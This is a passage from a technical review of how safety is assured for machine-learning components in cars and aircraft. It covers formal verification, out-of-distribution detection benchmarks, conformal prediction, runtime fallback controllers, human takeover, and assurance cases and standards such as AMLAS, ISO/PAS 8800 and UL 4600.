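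The proof also depends on the generator, which was trained on images from a driving simulator. Its images match held-out simulator images better than those of earlier generators do, but there is no formal guarantee that they match what a real camera would capture. Dirt on the lens or an obstacle of an unfamiliar shape could produce images that the proof does not cover.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

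*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to very capable AI systems, using three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The braking study is a small example. Its world model consists of the image generator and the equations of motion, and its specification is "stops before the obstacle".

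One argument for this programme is that neither failure counts nor searches in simulation can rule out very rare failures. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them. Retraining a network casts doubt on its whole operating record, but developers who rely on proof need only run the verifier again if the world model still holds.

Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply the first two components. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model, not to the world, and that the threats people most want to exclude involve physical and human systems too complicated to model well enough. Participants in *Science of Safe AI* object that strong bounds on language models are difficult to obtain, and that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could become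 so cautious that it is less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

Supporters reply that AI can do much of the work. Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition is good evidence that AI already makes verifiers easier to build, but weaker evidence about world models. A verifier's answer can be checked by mathematics or by running the network on a counterexample, whereas a world model has to be checked against the world. Showing by observation alone that conditions outside the model are extremely rare would take as many hours of records as counting failures directly.

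Dalrymple and colleagues allow for some of this. A world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, and a monitor can compare its predictions with what happens and hand over to a simpler fallback controller when the two differ. This helps if the mismatch appears in time. If a camera system mistakes a covered lorry for a bush, the world model may predict that it will stay still, and the monitor will find no mismatch until the lorry moves.

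The critics' objections are strongest for perception and open-ended tasks, where neither the surroundings nor the goal has a good mathematical description. They are much weaker for components like the ACAS Xu networks, which have a few measured inputs and rules that engineers can write as inequalities. Researchers have already used proof to find a fault in these networks and to rule out others over whole regions of inputs. Engineers can therefore give a learned perception system limited authority and prove properties of the simpler parts that act on its output, such as a rule that caps a car's speed according to the measured distance. The proof then holds for any output from the network, but the car is safe only if the measured distance is close enough to the true one.

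## Monitors and limits that act during operation

A developer who cannot prove that a perception model is right can still build a system that handles the model's errors. One way is to detect inputs that the model was not trained for and stop relying on the model. Another is to limit the effects of any output, right or wrong. Both need a safer action to fall back on, such as braking to a stop, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

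### Signs that an input is unfamiliar

Monitors have to work from indirect signs because, as *Science of Safe AI* notes, a running system has no correct answers to check its outputs against. The simplest sign is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the largest probability is below a threshold. But the probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these". In the earlier example with two features, the classifier gave a tank on a road a 99.94% probability of being a truck, which is too high for any sensible threshold to catch the error.

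A second sign is distance in feature space. Before its last step, a network reduces an image to a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest known class, in units of the spread $\Sigma$ of the training examples:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

This fails if the network never learned the features that set the new object apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Given one dog and one familiar image, the distance score picked out the dog only 54% of the time. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from trucks, and those features look much the same in dogs as in cats.

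A third method is the deep ensemble. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points, average their probabilities, and treat disagreement among the copies as a warning. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether networks trained on small photographs in ten classes could use their uncertainty to separate such photographs from pictures of house numbers. At a threshold that correctly identified 95% of one kind of image, a single network misidentified 32% of the other kind and an ensemble misidentified 20%. On heavily distorted photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 32 percentage points for the single network and still 21 for the ensemble.

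Ensembles take several times as much computation as a single model, and they help only if the copies make different mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that highly correlated copies give a narrow estimate of uncertainty even when their shared answer is wrong. The tank classifier is an extreme case, because gradient descent leads every copy towards the same maximum-margin solution, so all of them would classify the tank on a road as a truck.

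Li and colleagues argue that refining these methods cannot fix their basic flaw, which is that they do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Confidence measures how clearly the model can choose between known classes, and an ordinary photograph containing two known objects can lower it more than a new object does. The members of an ensemble trained on unlimited familiar data would agree almost everywhere, so their disagreement would rarely reveal the unfamiliar objects that still exist.

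Their argument is convincing for new kinds of object, but an alarm may be unwanted when a familiar object appears in new conditions. A network that has learned to ignore netting will recognise a tank covered with it. A monitor that uses the same features will probably not detect the netting, which does no harm if the network's answer is right. When Li and colleagues instead trained a network to give uncertain predictions for a collection of outliers, detection improved on most benchmarks of new objects, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar ones.

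### Current benchmark results

Detection benchmarks usually set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) did this with 3.1 million images from a prototype industrial sorting machine. The study trained classifiers on foods such as almonds and wheat and tested 22 detectors on everything else. Because a factory can rarely discard 5% of good products, it also reports results with 1% false alarms. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detectors missed, averaged over four tasks and two network designs.

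| Unfamiliar images | Best detector, 5% false alarms | Best detector, 1% false alarms | Model confidence, 5% | Model confidence, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 35.7 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Non-food objects | 19.8 | 36.9 | 60.7 | 82.5 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 75.8 |

The best detector compares patterns of activity in several layers of the network with those seen in training. It detected every landscape and household scene, but on the almond task it missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which are more important for a sorting machine to detect.

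Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. With 5% false alarms, the best of their ordinary classifiers and 21 detectors missed 64% of these images. On 11 older benchmarks, the best detector for one strong model missed between 1% and 48%.

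The researchers also tested models that match images to written labels, adding extra labels for things outside the known classes. When a language model suggested look-alikes for each class as the extra labels, the best miss rate was 51%. It fell to 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The images therefore contained enough information to detect these objects, but a developer who could list them in advance could also have trained on them.

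### Most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. In a million inputs there are 95 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one familiar input in 10,500 while still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones. That is roughly a hundred times stricter than the 1% at which Krumpl and colleagues' best detector already missed more than half of the unfamiliar foods.

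How much false alarms matter depends on the response they trigger. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one every two seconds on average. A car can still drive with that many if each one only makes it rely less on the camera and more on the radar, but not if each one makes it stop on a motorway.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system acts. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in succession would cut a 5% rate to 0.0125%. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever triggered the first false alarm is likely to trigger the next two. Waiting for more alarms also delays the response, and even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late to brake. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on agents trained by trial and error, found that some detectors separated normal from abnormal conditions well but were slow to cross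 the alarm threshold.

### When detection cannot be learned

Some of these failures come from the detection problem itself. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that is trained only on familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error on every mixture under consideration approaches the lowest that its class of models allows as the number of familiar examples grows.

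If unfamiliar inputs may come from any distribution, detecting them is not learnable for any class of models that can give more than one verdict. The difficulty arises where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. The best verdict there depends on which kind is more common, and familiar examples carry no information about that.

Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that a model can learn to tell them apart. A region with no training examples might contain unfamiliar inputs, or familiar ones too rare to have turned up. Fang and colleagues prove that models of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension) cannot in general learn the difference. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but even a small colour photograph has too many possible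 versions to sample, so meeting it helps little in practice.

These results concern the worst case, and the paper also gives conditions under which detection can be learned. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough to make detection learnable. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance $\tau$ apart, a detector can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. The number of examples needed may have no fixed limit, and until there are enough, the detector also rejects rare familiar inputs. This result agrees with the benchmarks, where detectors identify landscapes easily but confuse wood pellets with almonds. A developer can look for a gap between known kinds of input, but cannot measure one for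 objects nobody has thought of.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that should contain the right one a stated fraction of the time. Take a camera system that estimates the distance to an obstacle. The method works with any model $f$:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration examples that played no part in training.
2. Compute the error on each, $s_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
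3. For a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, take the error in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, rounding up, and call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new image $x$, report the interval from $f(x)-\hat q$ to $f(x)+\hat q$.

With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is two metres, the system reports "40 metres, plus or minus two". The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(y \in [f(x)-\hat q,\; f(x)+\hat q]\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

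If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true however good or bad the model is, but a poor model gets wide intervals.

The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and new examples would not change their joint probability. The rule also requires $k$ to be no larger than $n$, and so at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples, which is 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. With fewer, the method can guarantee only an infinite interval. Conformal prediction therefore needs more examples to guarantee a lower failure rate, just as counting failures directly does.

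The coverage guarantee is an average, like a test score. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a method can reach 90% coverage by covering every case of a familiar kind and none of an unseen kind.

Under distribution shift, even average coverage can fall below its target. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, aiming for 95% coverage. On data like the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every data set. The researchers then tested the methods outside the training conditions, for instance on concrete older than any specimen in the training set, or on a new type of engine fault. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that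 always give an interval. Some intervals stayed the same width however far the inputs moved from the training range, while others became so wide that they covered everything and were of no use to an engineer.

The twelfth method weights the calibration examples by the density ratio between use and training, and returns an infinite interval when too few of them resemble the new case. Under the severe shifts, it did so 85% of the time. An infinite interval is sensible if an engineer can run a physical test instead, but much less helpful if the machine has to act. For old concrete, even the few finite intervals it returned contained the true strength only 67% of the time.

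Detecting a shift in conditions is a poor guide to how much a model's reliability has suffered. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later data. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true outcome, had a target of 90%. It fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another, and the measured size of the shift had almost no correlation with the loss. A monitor that took a model out of service after any detected shift would have removed the model that lost 0.1 points as well as the one that lost 77.

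### A simple controller in reserve

The other approach does not depend on detecting whether the model is right. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex design, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-verified one can take over. Engineers now call designs of this kind runtime assurance. The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each step, the monitor calculates which states the system could reach by the next step if it follows the complex controller's command. If any of them lies outside the recoverable set, the simple controller takes over immediately.

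Only the fallback, the switching rule and the model of how the vehicle moves need the strongest evidence, and the proof methods in the last section often work for these. The complex controller can be a neural network of any size.

A control barrier function does the same job more smoothly, by trimming commands where Simplex would switch controllers. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive or zero when the state is safe, and then allow only those commands $u$ for which

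$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts positive, it never becomes negative.

Take a car at speed $v$, a distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, that can slow down by at most $a$. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$, so a natural margin is

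$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The distance shrinks at rate $v$, and the commanded acceleration $u$ changes the speed, so $\dot h = -v - vu/a$. Putting this into the inequality gives a limit on the command:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table shows the limit for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, with $\gamma = 0.5$ per second.

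| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | +7.0 |
| 60 m | 35 m | −1.0 |
| 30 m | 5 m | −7.0 |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8.0 |

At 100 metres the network can issue almost any command. At 60 metres the car must already be slowing gently, and at 25 metres only full braking is allowed. As long as the margin is not negative, full braking satisfies the inequality, so there is always a permitted command.

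The guarantee applies only if the car behaves as the equations assume. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, and the limits in the table would let it get far too close to stop in time. A half-second delay in the brakes adds another 10 metres. Engineers allow for both by subtracting a margin from $h$ and assuming weaker brakes, which also makes the car drive more cautiously on dry roads.

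The US Air Force has used a reserve controller in service since 2014, with a human pilot as the complex controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16 fighters, compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to become unable to clear the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft was diving at more than 600 knots when the system took over below 9,000 feet. The pilot survived and the aircraft was recovered safely.

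The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In each case the aircraft would probably have hit the ground without it, although a count of rescues does not give a failure rate. The design suits this hazard because the aircraft measures its position, speed and altitude accurately, the ground does not move, and climbing is nearly always safe.

### Measuring a distance and judging an object

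Limits of this kind work for quantities that sensors measure directly and with a known maximum error, such as distance, speed and altitude. Radar measures the distance to a lorry in much the same way whether or not the lorry resembles anything in the training data. If the reading can be wrong by at most three metres, engineers subtract three metres from the margin.

"Do not hit a pedestrian" is harder to enforce than "do not come within five metres of anything solid" because it requires the system to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, a rule that blocks attacks on anything but tanks usually relies on an image classifier to identify them, and it then fails whenever the classifier does. A distance limit can be increased by a few metres to allow for measurement error, but a category has no equivalent margin. A second sensor of another kind can help if the two do not fail together.

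Misclassifying an object can keep a system from making proper use of good sensor data, as happened when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A rule that tracked any solid object, whatever its label, would have kept those positions. Developers still rely on classification, partly so that cars do not brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

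A coarser limit restricts the conditions of use. A car can measure rain and darkness far more easily than it can recognise an unfamiliar vehicle, so its developers can forbid it to drive in combinations of conditions where the evidence is thin. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each combination, built up partly in "shadow mode", in which the model runs on real inputs but controls nothing. For $r$ recorded successes and failures, the simplest version of their method leaves a share of belief uncommitted equal to

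$$u = \frac{2}{r+2}.$$

Suppose a detector has 990 recorded outcomes in clear daylight and ten in rain at night. The uncommitted share is 0.2% for the first and 17% for the second. A single pooled record of 1,000 outcomes would show 0.2% and hide the gap. Herd and colleagues found weak spots of this kind when they applied the method to a detector of people in driving images. Someone still has to establish afterwards whether each output was right, and the method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each combination. (Armies restrict autonomous weapons in a similar way, by area, duration and type of target.)

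### Handing over to a person

Many designs use a person as the fallback, which works badly when the person has only seconds to respond. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but a system has to be designed for its slow users too, and a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the situation.

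People also stop checking automation that usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. They were not pilots and had other tasks to do, so the exact figures will not carry over to a cockpit. The effect is still a problem for any designer, because making automation more dependable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

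The Safety Board found that the Uber car's human supervisor had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and that the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an attentive driver could not have acted on that warning. Frequent alerts would not solve the problem either, because a supervisor who gets 500 false alarms for every real one will soon learn to ignore them.

Asking for help is more promising when there is time to wait for an answer. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can work even when some mistakes are permanent. They start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which one leads to high reward forever and which one leads to low reward forever. No learning algorithm can solve this by trial and error,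 because the agent can't undo a wrong first choice.

One proposed agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. The agent acts alone when the situation is close to ones it already knows and asks otherwise. As the run gets longer, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks both approach zero. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor would.

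The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent has a measure of similarity under which what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. Finding such a measure raises the same difficulty as recognising unfamiliar inputs. Progress can also be very slow. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1, and about four million times as many when $n$ is 10. A camera image has many thousands of numbers, so for a vision system the result shows that safe learning is possible in principle but gives little indication of how long it would take.

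The theorem also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, so a real system needs a safe way to wait for an answer. A warehouse robot can stand still, and an aircraft that can't see the runway clearly can climb away and try again if it has the fuel. For a weapon that circles in search of a target, holding fire is usually the safe choice, and the operator may have minutes to look at the picture. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile has no safe way to wait, because the missile could destroy the ship before an answer arrives.

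## How civil safety standards combine the evidence

A developer of a learned component usually has several kinds of incomplete evidence: test scores, a service record, simulations, and perhaps a proof about how the component responds to small changes in its input. An assurance case organizes this evidence to support a single claim about safety. Its writers split that claim into sub-claims and keep splitting until each one can be supported by a particular test report, analysis or record. Many industries draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions.

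When a claim depends on all of its sub-claims being true, the doubts about them accumulate. If five sub-claims are each 95% certain, the main claim is about 77% certain if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. Two pieces of evidence can support a sub-claim more strongly than one, but only if they would be wrong for different reasons. For example, a simulation and a proof could both be wrong because they assume too much grip on wet roads.

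### One claim in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case alongside the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an invented example, a network that finds stop signs in a driverless car's camera images. The main claim in the example is that the network meets its safety requirements on the British roads where the car will drive.

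| Stage | Sub-claim | Main evidence | Where rare conditions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector has the right safety requirements | Hazard analysis of the whole car | Hazards that nobody listed |
| 2. Requirements | The model's numerical targets capture those requirements | Expert review, simulation | Averages that hide failures in one condition |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced | Checks of images and labels | Combinations with few or no images |
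| 4. Training | The developers chose a suitable model | Development log, internal tests | Models with equal scores that differ on unfamiliar images |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on new data | Independent tests, proofs | Difficult cases chosen on purpose |
| 6. Deployment | The model stays safe in the real car | Tests on the car's hardware, monitoring | Changes after release |

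The first two stages turn a hazard into numerical requirements. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide by the number it will pass. If it may miss one sign every million miles and passes 20 every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 20,000. But the detector works on single video frames, and each sign appears in many of them, since a car at 30 miles per hour takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres. In the example, the detector must therefore detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

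It is easy to make a mistake when translating the requirement for signs into one for frames. A 95% detection rate per frame is more than enough if the missed frames are scattered at random. But if developers check the 95% as an average over all frames, and the misses all fall on the same signs, the detector could miss one sign in 20 completely, a thousand times the allowed rate. The next step involves even more averaging, because it combines all three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues expect developers to justify this target against the original three requirements, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

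Hawkins and colleagues' pedestrian detector has a similar problem. The car must locate people near a crossing, so no box the detector draws around a person may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy that rule, so the requirements must also limit missed people.

The stop-sign case explicitly addresses rare conditions through a second target, which requires the model to reach the same precision at every stated level of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These levels make 1,728 combinations, and the developers must find images of every combination that can occur. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% in one combination, they would need 59 independent signs without a miss, or about 102,000 signs for all 1,728 combinations. Even then, the tests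 would not cover a stop board held by a road worker, because being hand-held is not one of the six features.

The example's data have realistic flaws. The images were taken in Germany with a different camera from the car's, and so few show heavy rain that the developers add synthetic ones. The developers argue that the camera is acceptable because it performs comparably and has the same resolution. This argument is weak, because the eye-disease models of D'Amour and colleagues became less consistent with one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. A test with the car's own camera would be better evidence.

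For verification, Paterson and colleagues want people independent of the developers to collect realistic but difficult images, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. These tests are good for finding faults but do not give a failure rate on the road. A proof can supplement the tests. In the paper's example, a mathematical model simulates fog of adjustable strength, and a verifier tries to prove that fog below a given strength does not change the learned model's label for any image in the verification set. In an illustrative graph, the learned model meets its precision target up to a strength of 0.5. The developers can then argue that normal fog is thinner than this, provided they can relate 0.5 to real fog.

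The whole case also rests on AMLAS's explicit assumption that the safety analysis of the car identified the right requirements for the detector. If that analysis overlooked a hazard, all six stages can succeed without addressing it. The safety case for the whole car has to support this assumption.

### Planning for gaps in the data

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, lists objectives for autonomous systems instead of a fixed sequence of stages. Its guidance compares the list with AMLAS and finds that it covers the same topics (SCSC, 2022). For example, developers must show that the data capture the required behaviour and that tests have "an appropriate level of coverage".

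One objective is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". The model is expected to meet such inputs, and the surrounding system must cope with them. SCSC distinguishes these inputs from distribution shift. For example, if developers balance their training data so that every type of road sign is equally common, the mix on the road will differ from the mix in training, but each sign may still be familiar.

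To meet the objective, a system must detect inconsistent inputs and respond to them safely. The simplest detector that SCSC describes records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the data and rejects anything outside those ranges. It would accept an image with both heavy rain and dense fog even if the data contained them only in separate images. SCSC warns that the ranges can include combinations missing from the data, and it suggests alternatives, including measuring the distance to the nearest known example and checking for disagreement within an ensemble.

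The suggested responses to an unfamiliar input include using another sensor, declaring the output invalid, and replacing the input with the closest familiar one. Replacing the input is dangerous for a camera system, because the closest familiar scene to a road with a strange obstacle may be an empty road. Another objective, that the system tolerate incorrect outputs, is more useful when detection fails. A system can meet this objective by pairing the network with a simple conventional program and a safety switch, much like the Simplex design.

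SCSC leaves developers to justify what counts as "appropriate" or "tolerated" in their own system. This lets the objectives apply to many kinds of system, but a developer could cite a monitor that misses half of the unfamiliar inputs and claim to have met the objective. A convincing case would state the monitor's miss rate and show what happens when it misses an input. SCSC says its objectives are better supported by theory than by practice and does not yet regard them as proven through use.

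### Rules and standards in late 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the main civil documents on machine learning in aircraft and cars is binding. The aviation documents are guidance, proposals and a draft standard, and the road standards are voluntary. Ordinary certification requirements, including aviation's limits on failure probability, still apply to systems that contain a learned model.

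Issue 02 of EASA's guidance, published in March 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people and may act under their oversight. A proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, where a person may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposal until August 12.

The binding rules will come through a separate process. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

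In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how the operator will detect declining performance or drifting data after release. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output. A software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces.

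SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing an industry standard for developing aeronautical systems with machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee dates from 2019. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would need beyond the standard is due in mid-2027.

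For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard, but must later convert it into one or withdraw it. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that can support a convincing safety claim. It covers AI inside the vehicle and its interactions with AI outside, but not how those outside systems are developed. A companion document from 2025, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, has sections on monitoring vehicles in the field and managing changes after release. Its annex on AI is informative, ISO's term for text that contains no requirements.

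UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, centres on a safety case, which the developer must write for the whole autonomous vehicle and have independent assessors examine. The developer must also define measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in service, whether any claim in the safety case is false. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider, but it sets no pass mark for road performance and prescribes no technology. Two vehicles with different levels of risk could therefore both conform to it.

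### Favourable evidence and hidden doubt

Nancy Leveson (2011) argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposes that they instead try to find out how it could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who worked on the case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was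 complete.

This bias has more scope when the system is a learned model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour. Without one, it is harder to say which results would count against the system. The report also lists writing safety cases as a possible use of generative AI in the nuclear industry, which could make a fluent argument much easier to produce than good evidence.

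One reply is to make the search for counterarguments part of the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, and John Rushby ask developers to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the stop-sign detector, one defeater would be that all the missed frames belong to the same signs. The developers must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

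Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence judged by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. One measure of this is the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid \text{claim true})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid \text{claim false})}.$$

In the earlier tank example, a perfect score on familiar images does not support the claim that the model relies on shape. The ratio is 1, because a model that relies on the ground would score just as well. Correct answers on photographs of tanks on roads would have a much higher ratio. The same test is useful for any item of evidence in a case, although the probabilities are usually a matter of judgement.

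Independent review is a second safeguard, but a reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and the freedom to say no. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod case's independent adviser for failing to do the job properly.

Developers can also state how confident they are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show why this matters. Suppose an assessor believes that the failure probability is at most $p$, but with probability $d$ the argument is wrong and the system might then always fail. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

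$$p + d - pd.$$

If the assessor is 99% sure that the stop-sign detector misses no more than one sign in 20,000, the upper bound on its chance of missing a sign is about 1%, or 200 times the target. If separate road tests also rule out a miss rate above one in 100, even if the main argument is wrong, the bound falls to about one in 6,700, or three times the target. A modest test whose result holds even if another part of the case is wrong can therefore add more than further detail in the main argument.

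Calculating confidence for a whole assurance case is less reliable. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) found that proposed methods can give implausible results, and that their proponents usually support them with an illustrative example instead of an experiment or historical study.

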